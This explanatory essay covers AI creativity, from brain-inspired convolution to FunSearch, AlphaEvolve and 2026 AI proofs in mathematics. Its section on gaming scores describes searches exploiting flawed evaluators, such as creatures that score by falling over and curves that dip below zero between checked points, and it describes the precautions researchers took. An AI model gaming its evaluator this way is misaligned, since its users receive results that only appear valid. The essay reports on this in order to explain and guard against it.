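Fukushima based an early convolutional design on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings while working with neurophysiologists and psychologists at the Japanese broadcaster NHK. According to The Franklin Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima*, his first network, the Cognitron, could recognize patterns but did badly when they were shifted, rotated or partly hidden. In its successor, the Neocognitron, he alternated layers modelled on two types of cell in the visual cortex, simple cells, which respond to a line at a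 particular place and angle, and complex cells, which respond to a line at that angle anywhere within a small area.

Kamb and Ganguli's theory has two constraints, locality and equivariance. Locality can more plausibly be traced to the brain, because Hubel and Wiesel found it in the cells they studied. They didn't find the shifted copies of one detector that exact equivariance requires.

This is evidence for the hybrid route. Engineers simplified an idea from brain science, and the resulting networks produce new pictures partly because of that idea. But Fukushima borrowed it to recognize patterns, and AI researchers long regarded locality and equivariance only as limitations. Nobody used a theory of how people come up with ideas or chose convolution to make a machine creative.

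Convolution was useful, but image generators don't depend on it. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies two generators, one of them Stable Diffusion 3, that remove noise with transformers. So a design that Buonomano considers very unlike a brain can do the job that convolutional networks did.

The rest of the method draws even less on neuroscience. Sohl-Dickstein developed the first diffusion model in a lab run by Ganguli, a neuroscientist as well as a physicist. But Ganguli says in Slack's *What DALL-E reveals about human creativity* that they were exploring ideas in thermodynamics at the time. Supporters of NeuroAI could fairly say that neuroscience labs are good places to invent things, but that wouldn't mean the inventions come from facts about the brain. Researchers also built the first diffusion model about nine years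 before the theory of why these models are creative.

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two fields more directly in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*. They started with a standard model of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what we see, and added adjustable connections between its artificial neurons. Then they trained it to remove noise from photographs. The model learned to link neurons that respond to edges along the same line, as real connections in the visual cortex do, and could fill in broken outlines.

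Without the added connections, which were inspired by the brain, the model was much worse at removing noise and drew edges that weren't there. But the complete model only roughly equalled a standard convolutional network of the same size. Its main advantage is that researchers can see how it works. Yun and colleagues think brains and networks end up with similar methods because both adapt to the same regularities in natural images. If so, engineers can often find those methods by training networks on such images.

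All this concerns vision, and seeing a broken outline as a whole is very different from having an idea for a painting. The neuroscientist David Eagleman, also interviewed by Slack, says that image generators recombine what they have absorbed, as creative people do, but can't tell which results are good. Kamb and Ganguli's theory refines this claim for simple networks, where the standard is that each patch should resemble something in the training set. That rules out random noise but not trousers with three legs, and a person still has to choose the pictures worth keeping.

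## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: language models combined with evolutionary search

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often select the results worth keeping, because checking an answer may be much easier than finding one. In December 2023 DeepMind published FunSearch, which uses automatic checks to steer an LLM towards new results. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, followed in 2025. Both imitate biological evolution by keeping a population of programs, making altered copies of the good ones, and discarding many of the bad ones.

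Computer scientists have evolved programs like this for decades, a method called genetic programming. Mutation was the hard part because a random change usually breaks a program, so researchers had to design suitable changes by hand for each problem. A team including Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed that an LLM could write the changes instead, and used one to evolve programs for virtual robots. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) then applied the idea to open problems in mathematics.

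### How the loop works

The user provides an evaluator, which is a piece of code that runs a candidate program and returns a score, and a simple starting program. FunSearch then does roughly this:

```
put a copy of the starting program on every island
repeat until the budget runs out:
    island  = a random island
    parents = two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code
    child   = LLM(parents in order of score, then an empty function)
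    score   = evaluator(child)
    if child ran properly and gave a valid answer:
        store child and its score on the same island
    every four hours:
        empty the half of the islands with the lowest best scores
        restart each one with the best program from a surviving island
return the best program found
```

The prompt labels the worse parent as version 0 and the better one as version 1, and ends with the first line of version 2. The natural continuation is a function that improves on both.

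An island is a separate population. If there were only one population, the descendants of an early success could take over before a slower but more promising approach had time to develop. On each island, FunSearch also groups programs that get identical scores on every test, so that a hundred copies of the same idea don't crowd out the others. It chooses group i with a probability proportional to

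exp(score of group i ÷ T)

where T works like an LLM's temperature. If two groups score 480 and 490 and T is 10, FunSearch picks the better group about 73% of the time. If T is 5, it picks it about 88% of the time. T falls as an island fills up, then jumps back to its starting value, so the search keeps alternating between trying many programs and concentrating on the best.

### The cap set problem from start to finish

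A vector here is a list of numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if, in every position, their entries are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three form a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. (In the card game Set, it is a group of cards that contains no valid set.)

Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only for vectors with up to six entries. For six entries, it is 112. With eight entries, there are 6,561 vectors and far too many possible collections to check. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set of these vectors had 496 members.

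The researchers wrote a skeleton, the part of the program that FunSearch couldn't change. The skeleton used a function to give every vector a priority, then built a set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority vector that didn't complete a line. FunSearch evolved only that function, and the evaluator counted the vectors in the finished set.

The starting function gives every vector a priority of 0, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking vectors in numerical order. With two entries, it takes 00 and 01, skips 02 because that would complete a line, takes 10 and 11, and rejects the rest. The result is four vectors, the maximum. With more entries, it similarly takes every vector made up of 0s and 1s, so with eight entries the first program scores 2⁸ = 256, well short of the record.

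FunSearch eventually found a function that scores 512, a new record, so the LLM can't have copied it. The function is short enough to read. It compares entries at equal distances from the two ends of the vector, and the researchers used this symmetry to write out the construction by hand.

Only four of 140 runs found a set of size 512. At that rate, another 100 runs would have about a 95% chance of finding a set that large again.

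Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it was crucial to search for programs rather than for the sets themselves. Many of the best mathematical objects are highly regular, so a short program can describe them. One of FunSearch's later results has 237,984 vectors, but a few lines of code generate it.

That result came from a related problem, which asks how fast the largest cap sets grow as the vectors get longer. The growth rate is the nth root of the set's size, where n is the number of entries in each vector. The new set's rate is 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, but mathematicians had already proved that 2.2180 was possible by combining small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch found a better way to combine them, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that its code treated the entries in four groups of three. They restricted the search to constructions with this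 kind of symmetry, and the lower bound rose to 2.2202. The proven upper bound is 2.756.

About four-fifths of the improvement came after people had read the program, recognized that the symmetry FunSearch had found was a general idea worth using, and changed the search.

### Removing one part at a time

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes ablations on a version of the recipe problem in which a perfect solution has 3,003 vectors. The full system found a perfect solution in two of five runs. When the prompt included one parent instead of two, one of five runs succeeded. No run succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or without evolution. The version without evolution sent the LLM the same starting prompt every time and kept the best answer.

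With so few runs, the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance (P = 0.44 on a standard test). The average set size is better evidence. It also fell in every case, and the skeleton and evolution mattered most.

The researchers also replaced the LLM with random mutations. They designed these by hand, using FunSearch's best programs as a guide, and kept finding operations they had left out. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of a perfect solution, while FunSearch had needed about two million programs. The random version still did better than the researchers expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the selection process contribute a lot to FunSearch's results.

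Neither DeepMind team removed the evaluator. Without its scores, the loop would have no basis for choosing parent programs, and someone would have to search millions of mostly bad programs for a good one.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolves a single function of up to about 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. The prompts can include scores, research papers and advice from the user. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of LLM samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

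AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly in graphics and AI. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of numbers by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4-by-4 grid as a 2-by-2 grid of smaller grids and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

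AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of numbers that needs 48 multiplications and also works for complex numbers. People had been trying to improve on 49 for 56 years. Some other methods use fewer multiplications, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger grids. With repeated use of AlphaEvolve's method, the number of multiplications for n-by-n grids grows as about n^2.793, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's.

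AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by improving, over 15 mutations, a standard program that searches for multiplication methods. One mutation made the program randomly replace some of its numbers to encourage exploration.

The team tried 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve beat the best known result for 14, matched it for 38 and did worse for two.

| Matrices | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---:|---:|
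| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×9 | 104 | 108 |
| 6×6 by 6×6 | 153 | 156 |

On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Many of the known results are probably the best possible, so matching one isn't necessarily a failure.

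Google also uses AlphaEvolve's programs. One assigns jobs to machines in its data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Another speeds up a calculation used in training Gemini, cutting total training time by 1%.

In ablations on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution and worse without background information in the prompts. On matrix multiplication, it also did worse with only a small LLM. The team ran each version just three times, but these results agree with FunSearch's.

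### A trial on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of AlphaEvolve in mathematics. The team, which included the Fields medallist Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several, but it also missed some known results. The researchers say that experts could probably have made some of the improvements with traditional methods. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that a new problem usually took only a few hours to set up.

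For most problems, the researchers evolved programs that search for an object, as they had for matrix multiplication. Each program had a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. Programs that searched widely tended to do best early, and those that made fine adjustments tended to do best later.

They also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that would work for a problem of any size, and tested the programs on a range of sizes. This was harder, but it produced some of the most interesting results. In one case AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Google's Deep Think proved it correct, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form a computer could check. Another construction inspired a new paper by Tao.

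Using the most capable LLM didn't always give the best results. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs using only expensive models did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheap one, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

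AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements in a program produced small improvements in its score. This is a serious restriction, because a proof with one wrong step may be worthless, and a right-or-wrong verdict doesn't show which of two failed proofs was closer to correct. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore considered proofs outside FunSearch's scope, though reasoning models that don't keep an evolving store of programs have since found important proofs.

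### When the score can be gamed

Evolution improves whatever the evaluator measures, which may not be what the user wanted. Karl Sims needed a human to judge his evolved pictures, but in the 1990s he also evolved virtual creatures and scored them on how fast they moved. Some grew tall and scored well by falling over. The Sussex team's accidental radio was a similar case.

The same thing can happen in mathematics. Suppose you want a curve that never goes below zero, and the evaluator checks it at 1,000 points. The search may find a curve that dips below zero between those points and scores better than any valid solution. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because selection favours programs with higher scores whether or not their curves are valid.

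The DeepMind teams took precautions against methods that only appeared to work. The matrix evaluator rounded every number to a whole or half number so that an approximately correct method couldn't win. FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into as few bins as possible, and the team tested these on larger problems than those used for scoring. The team excluded any rule that explicitly used the number of bins, because it might work only at the original size. When AlphaEvolve sped up some of the code used to run an LLM, automatic tests compared the outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

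Building a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. Setting up one problem may take a few hours, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

Evaluators for poems or scientific theories are even harder to write. AlphaEvolve can use an LLM to grade qualities such as the simplicity of a program, but its designers didn't optimize it for this. An LLM judge also makes mistakes and has preferences, and a long search could exploit both.

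### Novelty search

A search can get stuck even when the score measures the right thing. For example, a robot in a maze might earn points for getting closer to the exit. If the exit is just behind a wall, the robot may keep going to that wall, because the real route starts by leading away from the exit.

Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already seen:

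novelty = average distance to the k most similar earlier behaviours

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is where it ends up. If k is 2 and the nearest earlier endpoints are 1 and 3 metres away, its novelty is their average distance, 2. Robots that keep ending up at the same wall soon score almost nothing, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze. In a 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley reported that novelty search solved a hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

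Novelty search works well in a maze because the maze has a limited number of places to go. Programs can be new and useless in far more ways, and novelty search doesn't reward value, so it could keep producing useless programs indefinitely.

MAP-Elites, one of the methods that inspired AlphaEvolve's program store, sorts candidates into a grid by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of features. A short program with a mediocre score can survive if no other short program does better, and its descendants may be useful.

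### Newer systems and doubts about evolution

AlphaEvolve has since raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese news report from March 2026. The old records had stood for between six and 20 years. One of the five is R(3,13), the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either three people who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers. AlphaEvolve raised its lower bound from 60 to 61.

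Other teams have changed almost every part of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *FrugalEvo* (2026) lists several other variants: ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover train the LLM during the search, AdaEvolve and EvoX adjust the search process as it runs, and CORAL coordinates several coding agents. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) combined teams of agents with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that an algorithm is correct. A proof covers every case, so it leaves much less room for gaming than tests do.

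Some recent work questions how much the evolutionary part matters. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems, most of them known for recommending or ranking things, in which no team had compared its system with a random search on the same budget. It also cites experiments in which the best strategy depended on the budget. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are less open to this criticism because their designers tested versions without evolution.

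*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a much simpler system that broke ten records for packing circles at a cost of $28. A single script keeps the current best program and asks an LLM to improve it once per round, without islands or a large store of programs. So a diverse population isn't always necessary, at least with a recent LLM and a problem whose solutions can be clearly scored. The system still depends on selection, because it keeps a new program only if it is better.

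### What came from biology

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve take their central idea from evolution, not from the study of the brain, and their islands come from 1980s research on genetic algorithms. Both systems also inherit the artificial neuron through the LLM. FunSearch's ablation with random mutations shows that the LLM matters, but FunSearch's designers didn't use a theory of how people think of new ideas.

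The process resembles Donald Campbell's theory of creative thought, blind variation and selective retention. But Campbell also borrowed from evolution, and an LLM's variations aren't blind. The model has learned from human code what a sensible change looks like, so some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote that code.

FunSearch is also relevant to Steven Byrnes's argument that an LLM with fixed weights can't keep building on its own discoveries. FunSearch's LLM didn't learn during a run, but progress accumulated in the store of programs, and each new prompt began from earlier successes. This shows that fixed weights don't rule out long chains of improvement. Byrnes could fairly reply that a better 20-line function is much easier to build on than a new branch of mathematics.

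In Boden's terms, these discoveries are exploratory. AlphaEvolve can rewrite its own prompts as well as its programs, but it can't detect that the evaluator is measuring the wrong thing. In the cap set work, the researchers themselves restricted the search to symmetric solutions.

FunSearch's critic for the cap set problem was a line of code that counted the vectors, whereas some designers now model critics on the brain's executive control network.

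## Two mathematical discoveries by AI in 2026

AlphaEvolve's method of gradual improvement is poorly suited to proofs, but in 2026 language models began to find proofs for famous open problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and nine mathematicians wrote comments on the proof. In September a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

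### Erdős's question about points in the plane

Among five points on a sheet of paper, at most seven pairs can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how quickly this maximum grows as the number of points, n, increases.

Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős saw that a finer grid does better, because diagonal steps can also have length 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* works through some examples. If the spacing is 1/5, a step of 3 across and 4 up has length 1, since 3² + 4² = 5². If it is 1/√65, there are even more such steps, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². On a 16-by-16 grid, the totals are:

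| Spacing | Neighbours at distance 1, ignoring edges | Pairs at distance 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

The finest grid does worse than the middle one because too many of the neighbours would lie beyond the edge. With more points you can afford a finer grid, and Erdős proved that the best choice gives at least

n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, though very slowly, since log log n is only about 5.4 when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

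He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. According to the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs is always below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. Refuting this required ever larger arrangements whose number of pairs stays above n^(1+δ) for a fixed δ greater than 0. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was about n^(4/3), so exponents between 1 and 4/3 had not been ruled out.

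Most experts believed Erdős was right. Nobody had substantially improved on his grid, and in 2023 three mathematicians proved that the conjecture holds for almost every other way of defining distance in the plane. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

### From one number system to a tower of them

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had found better arrangements than grids. It had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems as a test. The company describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies.

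What the model did is easier to follow if you treat the grid point a across and b up as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among them, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin, and there are four such products. Rotating each of these points about the origin by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn brings the total to 16.

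Using another prime that splits, 17, would double this to 32, but would also make the circle about four times as wide. The next two such primes, 29 and 37, would widen it by even larger factors. Erdős's grid gains so little because each doubling requires a greater widening than the last.

The model's proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions, and its degree is how many fractions you need to specify one of its numbers. For example, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a small prime splits into f pairs of factors, so it provides f choices instead of one.

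Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take a field of degree 2f in which the prime 101 splits into f pairs of factors. Combine factors from the pairs in as many ways as possible, and use the results to make numbers of length 1. (Dividing a number by its mirror image always gives length 1. For example, (2 + i) ÷ (2 − i) = (3 + 4i) ÷ 5, which is the 3-4-5 triangle again.)
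2. Represent each number in the field by f coordinates, each of which is a point in a plane. The field's whole numbers, suitably rescaled, form a grid in this higher-dimensional space. Keep the grid points whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of the centre.
3. In the fields used here, a number that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. So adding a number from step 1 moves every coordinate by exactly one unit, and many of the points stay inside the region.
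4. Throw away all the coordinates except one. This leaves points in an ordinary plane, and any two that differ by a number from step 1 are one unit apart.
5. Repeat with larger and larger f.

If step 4 gives about A^f points and B^f pairs, the exponent is log B ÷ log A. With A = 100 and B = 110, it would be about 1.02. The argument works only if B stays above A however large f gets. In most sequences of fields B wouldn't, because the grid becomes too sparse as the degree rises. But Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of fields in which the sparseness per coordinate stays bounded.

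The improvement is tiny. In the simplified proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin sharpened every step and, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), raised it to 1.014114. Even with that exponent, you would need about a million times as many points to guarantee 20% more pairs per point. Understanding AI drew a small arrangement built in a similar way, and its 1,345 points had 5,916 pairs, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points. The new arrangements have more pairs than the grid only when n is enormous, which is the case Erdős's conjecture was about.

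### Where the idea appears in the model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI published an abridged version, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as a "rewritten summary". The summary is therefore better evidence of which ideas the model tried than of exactly how it got from one to the next.

In Alon and colleagues' paper, the number theorist Arul Shankar reports that the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture rather than prove it. It went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics. At one point it observed that the best arrangements might involve number systems of enormous degree, suggested that this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and decided to look more closely at number fields. Shankar finds the crucial idea in a paragraph that begins "Suppose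 optimistically that", after which the model worked out the proof quite methodically.

So the model both generated and critiqued its own work. It produced the mathematics in a single attempt, with no separate evaluator scoring its ideas. People later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the explanation.

It probably wasn't a lucky accident either, because the model could repeat it. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often the model solved the problem, and it succeeded about half the time with the largest budget. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, then found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture when given a small hint.

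### What nine mathematicians thought was new

Most of the ideas in the proof had already been published. According to Alon and colleagues, the method of turning combinations of prime factors into useful numbers goes back to work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, though the details differ. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built towers of fields in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the new proof needs. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in many dimensions.

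The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in the unit distance problem. Victor Wang points out that sequences of growing degree had been decisive in other areas of mathematics, so even this technique was already known.

Sawin explains why a number theorist might have missed it. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick a more complicated field, keep it fixed, and use larger and larger numbers from it. This gives exactly Erdős's bound, whatever the field. Nothing in the calculation suggests that a higher degree would help, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of fields.

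Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He also considered increasing the degree but found this "very scary", because such calculations take a long time, are hard to guide by intuition, and often fail. He warns against looking at a finished proof and calling it obvious.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, thinks a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields to finish the job. Each of these is unlikely, and all four together are even less likely. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and a very wide knowledge of technical methods.

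They thought highly of the result. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times, calls it an outstanding achievement and the construction elegant and clever. Daniel Litt says it is the first result produced autonomously by AI that he finds exciting in itself. Tsimerman would accept the paper for any journal. But only Shankar says outright that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of the old one, and says he was a little less surprised once he learned this.

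Melanie Matchett Wood offers the best reason for caution. She believes that experts like the nine would have found a counterexample if they had got together to look for one and spent as much time on it as they did on reading the model's proof. She may well be right, but telling number theorists to look for a counterexample would already have given away part of the answer. As Wood says, nobody had any particular reason to do it. Choosing an unpopular direction and persisting with it is a large part of what people admire in creative scientists.

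The Fields medallist Tim Gowers suggests a way to make this more precise. (The Fields Medal is the highest honour in mathematics.) He measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it, using something like

difficulty = 2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time needed to finish the proof with their help. The first term is 2^k because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of them. There are 1,024 sequences of 10 bits and about a billion of 30 bits, so a proof that needs slightly longer hints can be far harder to find.

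For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors small. Gowers thinks these hints are fairly short, even after allowing for how surprising it was to look for a counterexample. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem would need much longer hints. He admits that he is speculating and doesn't expect the difference to protect human mathematicians for long.

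This measure is better than asking whether the idea was original, yes or no. It also fits Ma's finding that one small hint was enough for a weaker model. But it depends on which experts you have in mind. A hint that a number theorist finds obvious might mean nothing to a geometer, and the model was trained on both literatures.

### How 10,000 agents solved Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a perfectly continuous fluid. The Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do that because it is made of molecules, so a singularity would mean the equations no longer described the real fluid.

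Clay's official wording allows several answers, including an example in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and the flow breaks down. In words, the equation for the force is:

outside force = acceleration + momentum transfer + pressure gradient − viscosity

You could invent a flow whose speed becomes infinite and use this equation to find the force that would produce it. The force would normally become infinite too, which the problem doesn't allow. The hard part is to find a flow in which the terms on the right become huge but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. The solution in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, shrinking as it speeds up so that its total energy stays finite.

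OpenAI describes the process as follows:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, OpenAI's researchers set agents to work on all the open ones. The agents ran on a new internal model, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and exchanged messages within their groups.
2. The researchers gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to find a breakdown.
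3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They found a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
4. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They encouraged the groups to explore different approaches, then used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts.
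6. The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each sent about 270 messages and wrote about 13 million tokens, or roughly the text of 100 novels. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the cost was in the millions of dollars.

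Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how much the agents owed to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. While most of the field relied on computer simulations, they built singularities by hand. They combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade". The combined flow had a singularity, but the combined force was no longer smooth. The missing step was to build a similar cascade whose combined force was smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

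Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of adopting the method that he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been using. The magazine adds that OpenAI's proof follows a similar method, but that the company denies having seen their work.

OpenAI's people did more in September than in May. They chose which problem to concentrate on, decided when to pool the groups' results, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes paper itself acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. The unit distance proof is therefore the clearer example of a discovery by a machine, although the Navier–Stokes proof is more important.

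### What came from neuroscience

Neither of OpenAI's announcements mentions an idea from brain science. Both models use the brain-inspired artificial neuron, like the other neural networks discussed so far. OpenAI disclosed very little about how it designed and trained the models, so it may have used other ideas from the brain. But the ideas that mattered in the May proof came from number theory, and the September agents built on methods from the study of fluids.

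The September process has more in common with a research institute, or with the separate islands of programs in FunSearch, than with the brain networks described earlier. You could liken the separate groups to free association and the pooling of insights to control, but that comparison is too loose to be useful, because it would fit any committee that breaks into small groups and reports back. OpenAI's researchers didn't need to know how a mathematician's brain comes up with an idea in order to organise the 10,000 agents.

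This is strong evidence against the claim that creative AI requires understanding the brain, at least for people who judge creativity by its products. It is weaker evidence on whether brain science would be useful. The brain uses 20 watts, so a mathematician's brain would use under 2,000 kilowatt-hours in ten years of thinking about Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents surely used much more, so a supporter of NeuroAI could reasonably argue that engineers can still learn from brains how to find ideas using less energy.

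### People posed the problems

OpenAI's announcement in May said that people choose the problems that matter. Erdős posed one of these problems and the Clay Institute chose the other, so people, not the models, judged them interesting. Litt similarly says that human mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous results have come from running AI through whole lists of problems.

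Finding good questions is creative work, and AI did none of it in these two cases. But answering someone else's question can be creative too. Guth and Katz are no less admired for solving a problem that Erdős posed. In the unit distance case, Erdős asked for a proof or a disproof but wrongly expected a proof, while the model mostly looked for a disproof.

This limitation may not last. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) reported that algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at asking interesting questions and building theories.

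### A computer or an expert can check a proof

Because people can check proofs, someone who runs a model on hundreds of problems can discard the failures and announce only the successes. Wood points out that the published proof doesn't show the cases where an AI's claimed proof was wrong.

Checking mattered less in these two discoveries than in FunSearch. Mathematicians checked the unit distance proof after the model had finished it, and OpenAI says the Lean check came after the agents had found their proof. A check at the end can reject a bad proof, but it can't produce the idea of using number fields of growing degree. Human mathematicians could also check their proofs, but they hadn't found the unit distance proof in 80 years.

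People still have to confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the one mathematicians meant to prove, as Quanta Magazine explains.

The objection applies more strongly to fields such as fiction, which have no agreed criteria, so the two proofs are weaker evidence about creativity there.

### The proofs recombined known ideas

According to Understanding AI, the May model cleverly applied existing ideas but didn't invent any new techniques. Alon and colleagues found roughly the same. Boden would call this combinational creativity, and both she and mathematicians count it as real creativity. Wood says the result should remind them how often powerful things happen when someone applies ideas from one field to another.

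It is safer to call the discovery combinational, though there is also a case for calling it a small transformation. Shankar says that the proof changes the paradigm of Erdős's argument by fixing the primes and varying the field, where Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes. So the model did drop a definite rule. But number theorists had already dropped the same rule in other problems, and the proof leaves geometry's basic concepts as they were. Bloom regrets that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools, and Sawin finds serious obstacles to using it on the two most closely related problems.

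The dependence on older work also raises a question of credit. Wood notes that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related ideas. If a human author had left them out, readers would assume that the author had found the ideas independently. Readers can't assume that about a language model, so it is harder to say how much of the idea was the model's own, though no earlier paper contained the answer.

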